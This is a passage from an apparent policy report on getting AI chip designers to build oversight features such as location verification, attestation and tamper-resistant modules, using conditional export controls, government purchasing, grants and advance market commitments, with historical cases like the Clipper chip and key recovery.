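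The biggest difference is that phone owners wanted the lock, because they gain when a stolen phone stops working. In a diversion case, the buyer is often the smuggler or a front for one. Letting owners turn off the phone lock was harmless because only they could do it, but letting a chip's buyer turn off a location check would let a smuggler evade it. The phone case is therefore good evidence that owners will accept a feature against chip theft, but much weaker evidence that they will accept one against diversion.

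Apple and Nvidia also have different incentives. Apple earned nothing when a thief sold a stolen iPhone, and it could advertise the lock to new customers. Nvidia is paid for chips that smugglers buy through front companies, so in this respect it resembles the carriers as Gascón described them.

### Security features that turn into oversight features

Choosing features for their private value has a risk. If a designer sells a feature as security for the customer and a government later uses it for oversight, the customer may stop trusting the designer's other security functions. Some owners might refuse firmware updates, which would leave their chips open to attack and make the oversight less reliable.

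Critics can point to the Clipper chip, which was also supposed to improve security but gave the government built-in access. CNAS contrasts that chip with the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, which protects the owner.

In about six months, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from an optional management tool to a requirement for neoclouds abroad. A cloud company that installed it to find faulty machines may feel that Nvidia changed the terms.

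The designer can avoid this by telling customers from the start that the feature is for oversight, what it reports, who receives the reports and what it cannot do. The recipient matters a great deal. Maarten Bron of the test equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that people worry about a government or bank using their location, yet give it to Instagram without thinking.

A designer that discloses a feature's oversight purpose would lose some customers at once, but hiding it would only delay the loss. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building tracking into its chips when American politicians had only proposed it. Foreign buyers can follow the same debate in Congress, and many will assume the worst about a feature if the designer is vague about its purpose.

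However, disclosure will not make customers accept a feature they find unacceptable. The US government announced in 1993 that the Clipper chip would give it access to encrypted communications, and the chip failed anyway. A later law could also override a promise about how a feature will be used. Customers have more reason to believe a limit they can check for themselves. For example, a chip maker could publish the code for a location check so that customers can see it contains no command to stop the chip.

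## Offering easier export licences in return for the feature

Some buyers will pay for attestation or a location check, but hardly any will pay for a feature that a regulator controls. A government that wants such a feature has to give chip designers another reason to build it. BIS can offer permission to export, which designers value highly and which needs no public money. It can do this through a conditional export control, a rule that makes exports easier for chips with a specified security feature than for chips without it.

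BIS already attaches conditions to performance, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet them. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposes that BIS reward security in the same way. BIS would publish the properties that a chip needs, even if no chip has them yet, and leave designers to find a way of providing them. (Burga works at the Institute for Progress and co-wrote a CNAS paper with a similar proposal, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea.)

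### How the exchange would work

BIS would start by setting a security goal, and Burga's draft rule lets designers choose between two. A chip qualifies if BIS and the exporter can regularly confirm that it has not moved to a forbidden country, or if it becomes much less useful for forbidden work such as training large military-capable models. In both cases the feature must resist tampering or reveal it, and defeating it should require further resources for each chip. The draft gives most priority to avoiding false negatives, meaning smuggled chips that appear to be in the right place.

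The designer would then apply for certification of a chip model and prove that the feature works. BIS would judge the evidence with help from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical standards. One approval would cover every identical chip, which should keep applications low because a designer launches only a few AI chip models a year. By contrast, when BIS created a shipment-by-shipment notification system for some weaker chips in October 2023, it expected 3,000 extra applications a year.

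Once BIS has certified a model, customers can buy more of it without a licence. The exporter must report regularly on whether the chips still comply, and tell BIS immediately if it learns that somebody has defeated the feature. This gives the exporter a reason not to look for such cases, since BIS could revoke the certificate because of what it reports. BIS could reduce the problem by giving a designer time to fix any flaw it reports, and revoking the certificate immediately only if the designer hid the flaw.

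BIS may revoke a certificate if the chip no longer meets the goal. Revoking it ends future sales on the easier terms, but chips already abroad stay there with their flaw. This is another reason to prefer features that the designer can repair with a firmware update.

The government can favour chips certified as secure by loosening the export limits on them or by tightening the limits on all other chips. Burga prefers tightening, because certified chips would stay under the existing limits and smugglers would be no better off than before if the feature later failed. Burga also prefers this approach to a general mandate, which could force companies to install mechanisms that are not ready. A designer that needs more time could keep selling chips without the feature under the tighter limits.

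A conditional control also helps when two rivals are each waiting for the other to adopt. In the invented example, adopting alone cost designer A $2.15 billion, so A had to be at least 70% sure that B would follow. Under a conditional control, A earns the exemption whatever B does. If the limits would otherwise end $20 billion of A's sales, the exemption saves A $14 billion of profit a year. A should adopt alone if it sees more than about a 15% chance that BIS will restrict uncertified chips and honour the exemption.

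### From a request for ideas to a rule

When BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, it asked the public for ideas on "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models. According to CNAS, BIS added that it could then exempt chips with such features. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the request in Chaudhry and Klein (2024), *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments*, and announced its own on-chip governance project.

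The invitation promised designers nothing in return, so they could do little with it. In January 2024 CNAS proposed turning it into "advance export market commitments", a name borrowed from the purchase promises that governments have used to encourage new vaccines. The Commerce Department would publish a set of features and promise export market access to designers that built them. For example, it could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to replace country-wide limits with limits on particular users. CNAS thought this would pay for research without public money, because export restrictions cost chip firms so much revenue.

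CNAS also suggested easier licences for lower-risk customers in China. Burga rules that out, because a determined government could probably defeat the feature. Burga's position seems safer for now, because a Chinese state laboratory could take apart as many chips as it needed, and no designer has shown that its features would survive that.

CNAS gave a more concrete example in December 2024. Exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam would get a presumption of approval if the chips had secure location verification and a presumption of denial if they did not. BIS already had both presumptions in its rules, so it would only have had to decide which presumption applied to which chips.

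The following month, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, mentioned location verification by ping. It required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and set quotas for most countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts each quota at about 50,000 H100s through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. A data-centre company could get a separate allowance by becoming a National Validated End User, a buyer that BIS had vetted for one country. Its allowance would rise to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, the latter worth $8 billion at the same price per chip.

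Applicants had to describe to BIS their ability to verify that their chips had not left the country, and BIS gave ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. Burga calls this the most concrete case of a conditional export control so far. But BIS asked only for a description and set no standard for it. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the 19 guidelines that approved companies had to follow, and none of them requires location checks. The reward also went to the data centre, so Nvidia would have gained only if applicants had started choosing chips because they could answer pings.

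Nobody found out how BIS would have judged the applications. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidelines were still in the published regulations in August 2026.

### What certification would be worth

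Burga's proposal builds on a smaller exception in the same rule, which let a single customer receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without counting them towards any country's quota. Burga would cut the allowance to 200 in countries where diversion seems likely, but keep it at 1,700 for certified chips. These countries include Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, India and Vietnam.

| Yearly allowance per customer | Uncertified chips | Certified chips |
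|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 3.2 million | 26.9 million |
| In H100s | about 200 | about 1,700 |
| In GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip | about 53 | about 449 |
| Value at $25,000 per H100 | $5m | $42.5m |
| Front companies needed to buy 140,000 H100s | 700 | 83 |

Burga values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, which implies $25,000 each. At that price, certification is worth up to $37.5 million a year in permitted sales to each customer, or about $26 million in profit at the hypothetical designer's 70% margin. Two customers buying the maximum would cover the designer's $50 million engineering cost, and 16 would make up for losing 1% of its foreign sales.

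Few customers would be worth that much, however. One that wants 300 chips would add only $2.5 million in permitted sales. A customer that wants more than its allowance can still apply for a licence. The big cloud companies buy far more than 1,700 chips, so they would need another form of permission with or without the feature. The total reward therefore depends on the number of mid-sized buyers in the listed countries.

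The GB300 row uses CSIS's conversion. BIS measures the cap in computing power, so the same cap covers fewer chips as they improve. If computing power also gets cheaper, the dollar value of certification falls unless BIS periodically raises the cap.

The lower cap would hinder smugglers less than it might seem. With an allowance of 200, they would need 700 front companies instead of 83 to buy the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled in 2024. If each company cost $3,000 to set up, all 700 would cost $2.1 million, compared with $3.5 billion for the chips. Running 700 plausible businesses without any of them attracting attention would be harder. Smugglers could also buy certified chips under the higher cap, so the proposal still depends on location checks that work.

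### The key-recovery bargain of 1996

The United States has tried this kind of exchange before, with encryption. In the mid-1990s, companies could easily export software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. Foreign customers wanted longer keys, and American companies wanted to sell software that used them.

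In October 1996, after the Clipper chip had failed, the Clinton administration offered companies a new deal. For two years from January 1997, a company could export products with 56-bit encryption after a one-time review if it committed to building and selling products with key recovery. Key recovery lets someone other than the user, such as an outside firm or a department of the customer's own company, unlock the data so that police with a court order can read it. Companies could export products that already had key recovery whatever their key length.

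Each company filed a business plan with milestones. The permission lasted six months at a time, and the government renewed it if the company was making progress. The first three approvals, in February 1997, went to Digital Equipment, Cylink and Trusted Information Systems. Several dozen companies had filed plans by 1998, and IBM led an industry alliance to make the different recovery systems work together.

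Some companies built what they had promised. Trusted Information Systems sold a system called RecoverKey, and IBM developed its own, but there was little demand for either. A business might want to recover stored files if an employee lost a key or left, but it had almost no reason to recover a message in transit, because the sender could send it again. The police wanted access to both. In May 1997, eleven well-known cryptographers and security researchers warned that a recovery system on the scale the government wanted would be very expensive and would give attackers new ways to get at the data.

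Foreign buyers could get encryption from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Most allied governments also declined to adopt key recovery, so their companies could offer strong encryption without it.

The reward also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Customers now had good reason to want longer keys than the deal allowed. In September 1998 the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of almost any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. Companies that had spent money on key recovery ended up with the same export permission as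 those that had not.

Under the 1996 deal, the government gave the reward for a plan, so a company could export for two years without finishing the feature. A scheme can easily avoid this weakness by making the designer show a working feature before getting the reward, as Burga's does.

The lack of demand is a harder problem, though how far it applies to AI chips depends on the feature. Buyers have less reason to object to a ping, which reveals only roughly where a chip is, than to key recovery, which gave outsiders access to the customer's secrets. Buyers of AI chips also have far fewer foreign suppliers than buyers of encryption software had. Offline licensing is closer to key recovery because it gives an outsider power over the customer's machine, and buyers would probably resist it in much the same way.

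### The encryption rule of 2016

A later offer of this kind worked much better. Export controls cover technical data as well as goods, so an American company that stored controlled designs on a foreign server could break the rules even if no foreigner read the designs. In 2016 BIS exempted such data if the company encrypted it to a high standard. The State Department later made a similar exemption for military data. Burga reports that consultants advised companies to meet the standard, and that all the major US cloud providers now offer and advertise services that meet it.

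The rule rewarded companies for encrypting their data, which they already had their own reasons to do. Some would have encrypted it anyway, though Burga treats the widespread compliance as a success for conditional controls. BIS needed few extra staff, because companies could check for themselves whether their encryption met the standard.

That last advantage would be hard to repeat with AI chips. In 2016 the company and BIS both wanted to keep outsiders away from the data. A location check has to work even against the chip's owner, so BIS cannot let the owner decide whether the check is good enough.

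### When controls loosen anyway

A designer gains nothing from an exemption if the restriction disappears. Chip companies understood this in early 2025 and opposed the restriction itself. SIA (2025) told BIS that the restriction's quota system covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products" and risked undermining American leadership. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule the following month, Malaysian and Singaporean buyers could get uncertified chips without a licence, so a certificate for sales there would have been worth nothing. This lasted about 18 months, until the November 2026 rule.

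The government also loosened controls on China without asking for any oversight feature in return. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable chip in China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

The H200 terms took effect in January 2026. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) lists what an exporter must certify to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The chip must be on sale in the United States, with enough supply to avoid delays for American buyers. The exporter must not send China more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in the same chip. The Chinese buyer must check its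 own customers, physically secure the chips and keep military users out. The exporter must also name any remote users in China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

An independent US laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, before export. This testing requirement seems to be how the government collects its 25%. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, and exports to China from anywhere except the United States still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States for testing, and Flanagan and colleagues expect them to incur a new 25% import tariff when they do.

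None of the conditions requires location verification, although Nvidia had privately demonstrated its software the month before. A 25% charge on one quarter's licensed sales of $2.4 billion would come to about $600 million, hundreds of times the estimated cost of software-only location verification. A company willing to give up that much revenue for access to a market would probably pay for the engineering too, which suggests that the government could have asked for the feature.

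China was a poor place to offer easier licences in return for the feature, because a location check would have given Beijing another reason to refuse the chips. The offer would be more likely to work for sales to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. But chip designers learned from the H20 and H200 deals that they can win back a market by paying or lobbying, and each such deal gives them less reason to build a feature to get the same access.

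### Whether designers will believe the promise

A designer has to spend money on a feature now and trust BIS to honour the exemption later. Nvidia has already seen the rules change after it designed chips to comply with them. It designed the A800 and H800 to meet the October 2022 limits, and BIS restricted both a year later. Its next chip, the H20, came under a licence requirement in April 2025.

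BIS may find it easier to keep a promise of easier licences if the promise depends on a chip's security features rather than its performance. As AI methods improve, developers can do more with weaker chips, so officials have reason to keep lowering a performance limit. Those improvements don't make a working location check less useful in the same way, although attackers may learn to defeat it.

Still, BIS can change its policy very quickly. Export-control law exempts it from the usual duties to publish a proposed rule, take comments and delay the rule's start date, as BIS pointed out in its October 2023 rule. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued unexpected guidance to close a loophole it had created a year earlier, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have been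 buying the most advanced chips in the meantime.

The November 2026 rule went further. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that supplying chips for renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. BIS's announcement said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A chip designer therefore has to consider whether other parts of the government will honour a promise from BIS.

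Doubt about whether the exemption will last hurts slow projects most. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 30% chance each year that the government will scrap it. A firmware feature that takes six months to build has about an 84% chance of being ready while the exemption still exists, compared with 24% for hardened hardware that takes four years. Conditional controls are therefore much better suited to location checks than to features that need new silicon. BIS abandoned its January 2025 rule after four months, which was too soon even for the firmware feature.

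BIS could give each certificate a fixed term, for example five years of easier licensing unless somebody defeats the feature. The designer would then know how long it had to recover its costs. BIS could still break that promise, but only by openly withdrawing a certificate. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and the Chip Security Act has a clause on looser controls for chips with security features.

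### Who would test the feature

BIS lacks the staff to test the features itself. Its workload is also growing, because data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence under the new rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

BIS could get round this by adapting its H200 rule, which requires the exporter to have the chips tested by an independent laboratory with no Chinese owner. BIS could require the same for certification. But according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the H200 laboratories verify performance specifications. Testing an oversight feature is different because it means paying skilled people to attack it, which measuring a chip's speed does not require. Even if they fail, someone else may succeed a year later.

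CNAS points to a NIST standard for secure processors that could supply some of the laboratories' criteria. The standard has four levels of protection and covers physical attacks. BIS could require a low level for chips going to trusted countries and a higher one where diversion is more likely. CNAS also recommends paying outsiders who find flaws, so that testing would continue after BIS had certified a chip.

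### What the November 2026 rule rewards

The new rule restores much of the appeal of Burga's proposal. Exports to five countries now need licences, and all of those countries except Brazil are on Burga's list, so an exemption could again protect designers' sales there.

But the rule does not seem to reward any oversight feature. The exemption in the five countries depends on the buyer's parent company and the seller's reports, not on the chip. For remote access, sellers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers. National Law Review says it is a warning sign if a data centre cannot supply enough information. A ping would not help with those checks. If a designer develops reliable metering, it might let a data centre prove that its Chinese customers stay below the threshold.

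Location verification would fit the five-country licences better. BIS could presume approval for chips with a certified location check, as CNAS proposed for Vietnam and the Emirates, and keep reviewing other chips case by case. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so a company or an outside group could still suggest this.

Nvidia already requires Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, so it would need little new engineering to qualify for easier licences. The licences would matter more to AMD, which would lose sales in those countries if only Nvidia's chips had the easier terms. They would also give Nvidia a reason to keep its requirement after Congress turns to other issues.

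## Using government purchasing and public money

Governments buy AI chips for research, defence and public services, so they could require oversight features in the chips they order. They could also pay for the engineering. A signed purchase order is harder to cancel than an export exemption, which BIS can withdraw quickly.

### When one customer's order changes every chip

A designer that wins such an order has to decide whether to build the feature into every chip or only into that customer's. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new security circuit adds $10 to the cost of each chip, other customers will buy 5 million chips of the same model, and a second version without the circuit would cost $100 million to design and test. Including the circuit in the other customers' chips would cost $50 million, so the designer would make one version. If the circuit added $50 per chip, the total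 would be $250 million, and the designer would make two versions.

The order must also be big enough to interest the designer and arrive before the designer has settled the circuits. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), Molly Just of the US Defense Department said it was hard to get into commercial design cycles that early.

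Chip designers can leave firmware features out of other customers' chips at almost no cost, unlike features that need new circuits. If the US government ordered chips with a firmware location check, it would probably get them, but the order wouldn't add the check to the chips in Malaysia. Government purchasing therefore suits features that need new circuits, while conditional export controls suit firmware.

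### How much governments buy

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year.

Government orders are tiny by comparison. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £400 million for specialised chips, as part of a £750 million supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips that will be the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. The department gave no price, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, but the chips would cost about $3.1 billion at $31,000 each, the average in the Super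 Micro smuggling case.

| Government purchase | Approximate value | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| UK advance commitment for new chips | $0.2bn | 2 hours |
| All specialised chips for the UK supercomputer | $0.55bn | 6 hours |
| The whole UK supercomputer | $1.0bn | 11 hours |
| Chips for Solstice | $3.1bn | 33 hours |

The companies' totals include buildings, so the table slightly understates how much the governments spend relative to the companies. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure. If that share is typical, the chips for Solstice cost about as much as the four companies spend on such equipment in two days.

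Governments are more important customers when counted together. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion of "sovereign" revenue in that financial year, a little under a tenth of its sales. But this revenue comes from many national projects with no common specification. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia now groups sovereign buyers with neoclouds and ordinary businesses. According to Tom's Hardware, that category brought in $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, compared with $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies.

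The public share has also been shrinking. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of known AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. The true public share is probably lower, because companies have more reason to keep their machines secret.

No single government can expect Nvidia to redesign a chip for its order. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the same chips to a buyer with no special requirements.

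### Purchasing rules that changed products

The US government has nevertheless changed some products while buying only a small share of them. In June 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only qualifying computers, monitors and printers starting that October, with exemptions for cost or lack of supply. By about 2000, roughly 80% of new computers and 95% of new monitors in the United States met the standard.

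Makers could borrow the power-saving technology from laptops, which already needed it to conserve their batteries, and a separate line without it would have saved them little. Private buyers also got lower electricity bills. The order was not the only cause of adoption, because many manufacturers had joined the scheme before Clinton signed it. A feature can also be present without having much effect. Agencies had to buy machines with the sleep mode turned on, but surveys of offices about ten years later found that few desktop computers went to sleep.

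FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. NIST published the first version in January 1994. A manufacturer sends its module to an accredited laboratory for testing, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive data, and a 2002 law ended their power to waive the rule. The two governments have issued more than 4,000 certificates.

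CNAS suggests adapting the FIPS 140 standard for oversight features. The standard's second level requires a module to show signs of tampering, and the third requires it to erase its keys if someone opens it. Banks and cloud companies wanted the same assurance as federal agencies, so makers had a larger market for certified modules. The main drawback is that reviews have often taken more than a year. Each certificate covers one version of a module, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and one with the latest security fixes.

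The Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores keys and records which software a computer loads at start-up, took longer to come into wide use. In July 2007 the Pentagon ordered that its new computers include one where available. Makers were already fitting the modules to business laptops, and hundreds of millions of PCs soon had them, but most owners never used them. Many machines arrived with the module turned off. PC makers also omitted or disabled it in computers for China, which restricted foreign cryptography.

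In 2016 Microsoft required PC makers to include a newer version of the module in new Windows 10 machines, and in October 2021 it made that version a condition for running Windows 11. CNAS says many video games now also use the module to prevent cheating. The Pentagon's order helped put the hardware into computers, but people began to rely on it only 14 years later, when the company that controlled their software required it.

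### Why the Clipper chip failed

The government also placed orders for the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993, the same month as the Energy Star order. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with legal authority could use this block to identify the chip, obtain both halves of its key and decrypt the call.

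The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 AT&T phone devices with the chip to start a market for it. Few private buyers followed. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a flaw in the design let users keep the police out. The Center wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The chip checked the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could forge a block that passed in about 65,000 tries on average. The encryption would still work, but the police could not decrypt the call. Similarly, a smuggler wants to keep an AI chip's computing power but remove its oversight.

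Clipper failed and the other three spread because only the others were in demand outside government. Banks wanted certified encryption, offices wanted lower electricity bills, and Microsoft wanted computers that start up securely. Hardly anyone outside government wanted police to have access to their calls, and buyers could get encryption without that access. The size of the government's order does not explain the difference, because federal agencies were a minority of the market in every case.

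A government order could help attestation spread because many other customers want it too. Almost no other customers want offline licensing, so a government that orders chips with it should expect to be the only buyer.

### Reaching private buyers

A government can gain more influence by setting conditions for companies that want something from it. For example, cloud companies generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, a US security scheme, to sell to federal agencies. FedRAMP requires cryptography certified under FIPS 140, so a rule for federal agencies also became a rule for Amazon and Microsoft. FedRAMP could require attestation from AI chips in the same way.

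A cloud company can limit the effect of a purchasing condition by keeping a separate version of its service for the government. Amazon and Microsoft both run data-centre regions for US government customers. A new condition might apply only to the chips in those regions, unless it covered every AI chip the company owns. A company would accept a condition that broad only if its federal business was worth more than the cost of complying everywhere.

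Governments have leverage over data centres through land, electricity and tax relief. The UK helps private companies build data centres in its AI Growth Zones, and the government counts £28 billion of confirmed private investment. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres. Governments could make a lease or grid connection conditional on the tenant using chips with a particular feature.

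More than 30 US states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a tax rate of 6%, the exemption is worth $1,800 on a $30,000 chip. If a state limited the exemption to chips with a tamper-resistant meter, most buyers would probably ask for the meter, provided it cost much less than $1,800.

These conditions fit metering better than location checks because they apply to chips in the country that sets them. Large training runs happen in American data centres, but smugglers mostly divert chips through other countries.

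Export promotion reaches those other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme that helps groups of companies export complete packages of AI chips, models and software, with access to federal loans and guarantees. Each package must include measures to keep the AI systems secure, so the department could add location verification to those measures. UK export support is at an earlier stage. The government's export-finance agency is exploring ways to fund British AI hardware in overseas data centres.

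A cheap loan could easily be worth more than the feature costs. If a foreign data centre borrowed $1 billion at an interest rate one percentage point below the market, it would save about $10 million a year. That is ten times the estimated cost of building and running software-only location verification for several years. But smugglers can do without the loan, so export finance would mostly put the feature in honest companies' chips, though that would still leave investigators with fewer chips to check.

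### Requirements from the cloud companies

Cloud companies can also press chip makers for hardware security. Chris Irvine of the chip designer Qualcomm told the National Academies workshop that big customers such as cloud providers largely drove his company's security work. Cloud companies are also becoming more important customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest increased their share of the world's AI computing power by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

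Companies that buy data-centre hardware set joint requirements through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook started in 2011 to share data-centre designs. CNAS says its members include almost every large semiconductor and computing firm. In 2020, for example, Facebook and Microsoft published a common specification for the storage drives they buy, which required signed firmware. A drive maker that met it could sell to both companies without making two versions.

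The project also runs a security audit programme called S.A.F.E. A supplier gives its firmware code to an approved outside reviewer, who looks for flaws and publishes a short signed report. The report includes a digital fingerprint of the code, so customers can check that they have received the version that was reviewed. One audit can then serve many customers, so the supplier doesn't have to show its code to each of them. Members have also developed Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside a chip.

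A government could use this system by writing the same tests into its own orders. Participants in the National Academies workshop similarly called for buyers to agree on shared security measures and put them in procurement requirements. Nvidia would find it much harder to turn down a specification from Amazon, Microsoft and the Pentagon together than one from the Pentagon alone.

Cloud companies want attestation, but they have little reason to ask for meters or bandwidth limits that would apply to their own training runs. The Open Compute Project is therefore a good route for attestation and secure firmware, but the government would have to add meters and bandwidth limits by other means.

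### Grants, prizes and tax credits

Public money can pay to develop a feature, but the cost of engineering is seldom what stops a large designer. In the example of the designer with $60 billion in foreign sales, a grant for the whole $50 million engineering cost would raise the break-even loss of customers only from 3.2% to 3.3%. Such a grant also does little to align commercial incentives with the government's. Intel's Shawn Fetterolf told the same workshop that these incentives do not match, and that security decisions ultimately depend on costs and benefits.

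Grants are more useful for features that nobody yet knows how to build, such as on-chip metering or protection against an attacker who owns the chip. CNAS recommends funding this work through several US bodies, including DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Microelectronics Commons, a Pentagon programme that helps turn laboratory work into prototypes. CNAS also wanted Natcast, the non-profit that ran a national semiconductor centre, to hold a "grand challenge" for secure oversight features. The challenge would need a new host, because the Commerce Department withdrew Natcast's funding in August 2025.

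The UK's hardware plan includes £18 million for related research on hardware security, in areas such as memory. It also promotes CHERI, a British processor design that blocks a large class of attacks on memory. CHERI could make the code for an oversight feature harder to attack, but it would not by itself let an outsider check how a chip is used, because it protects a computer's owner from intruders.

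ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds riskier projects. Its Scaling Trust programme, which aims to help AI agents cooperate securely and check one another's claims, has a budget of nearly £50 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months. Part of the money is for new "cyber-physical trust primitives", which might include hardware that can prove facts about itself. The programme also holds open competitions with a multi-million-pound prize pool.

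With a prize, the government pays only for success, so it does not have to guess which team will succeed. But competitors have to fund their own work, which favours established firms. Prizes are particularly suitable for finding flaws, because attacks are cheap to try and easy to verify. CNAS recommends paying people who find flaws, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could run those payments.

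Tax credits are the least precise of these tools, because a company gets them for spending money, whether or not the feature works. The main US credit for the chip industry covers 35% of investment in factories and equipment, so Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make its chips, benefits little from it directly. Congress would have to create a separate credit for oversight features and define which spending counts.

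### The vaccine commitment

Like a prize, an advance market commitment pays for success, but it does so through guaranteed sales. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes it as a binding commitment to create a market for a product that nobody has yet developed commercially, if the product meets specifications agreed in advance.

The best-known example involved vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. Drug companies had little reason to build factories for countries that could not pay much. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to change that. To qualify, a vaccine had to meet a published profile, which included the strains it had to protect against, and pass the World Health Organization's checks. A company that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years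 at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of them.

GSK and Pfizer signed in March 2010, each promising 30 million doses a year. The full fund corresponded to a target of 200 million doses a year, so each company was entitled to 15% of it, or $225 million. That paid for a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each had promised in total. The first country began vaccinating that December. The economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the scheme had saved about 700,000 lives.

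Nobody knows how many of those children would have got the vaccine anyway, but Kremer's team points out that it spread faster than a rotavirus vaccine without such a commitment. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that the money went to two large companies whose vaccines were almost ready. That is a fair criticism of the scheme as a way to encourage invention, but its main purpose was to get the companies to build enough capacity. The scheme is therefore good evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can produce one that is still years away.

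The UK is using £150 million of the £400 million for its supercomputer's specialised chips as an advance commitment to buy new chips for running AI models. DSIT, the UK's technology department, planned to award the commitment in summer 2026. The chips have to outperform the best existing hardware, but a government could write a similar contract with security requirements.

### A commitment for a tamper-resistant module

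*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a module that might suit such a contract. Two of the four authors worked at ARIA. The module seals an AI chip and a small secure processor inside one enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the secure processor, which can enforce rules or sign statements about the chip's work. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the module erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

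The team was building a prototype for less than $5,000 a unit, most of that for the AI processor, but did not intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements. The team expected the research to take several years. The figures that follow are therefore invented.

Suppose a finished module would cost $120 million to develop and $200 each to make, and the supplier sees a 60% chance that it will pass the test. A group of governments promises to buy 200,000 modules, enough for two machines the size of Solstice. The supplier breaks even at a price of

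$200 + $120 million ÷ (0.60 × 200,000) = $1,200.

The governments offer $1,400 per module to make the project worthwhile, which gives the supplier an expected profit of $24 million. They pay $280 million in total if the module passes and nothing if it fails. The module would add just under 5% to the price of a $30,000 chip.

A grant would be cheaper on average. The governments could pay the $120 million for development themselves and then buy the modules at cost for another $40 million if the project succeeded. This would cost them an average of $144 million, against $168 million under the commitment. The extra $24 million is the supplier's expected profit, and in return the supplier bears the loss if the module fails. Under the commitment, the governments also don't have to judge in advance which team is most likely to succeed.

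The pass test needs as much care as the price. It could have four parts:

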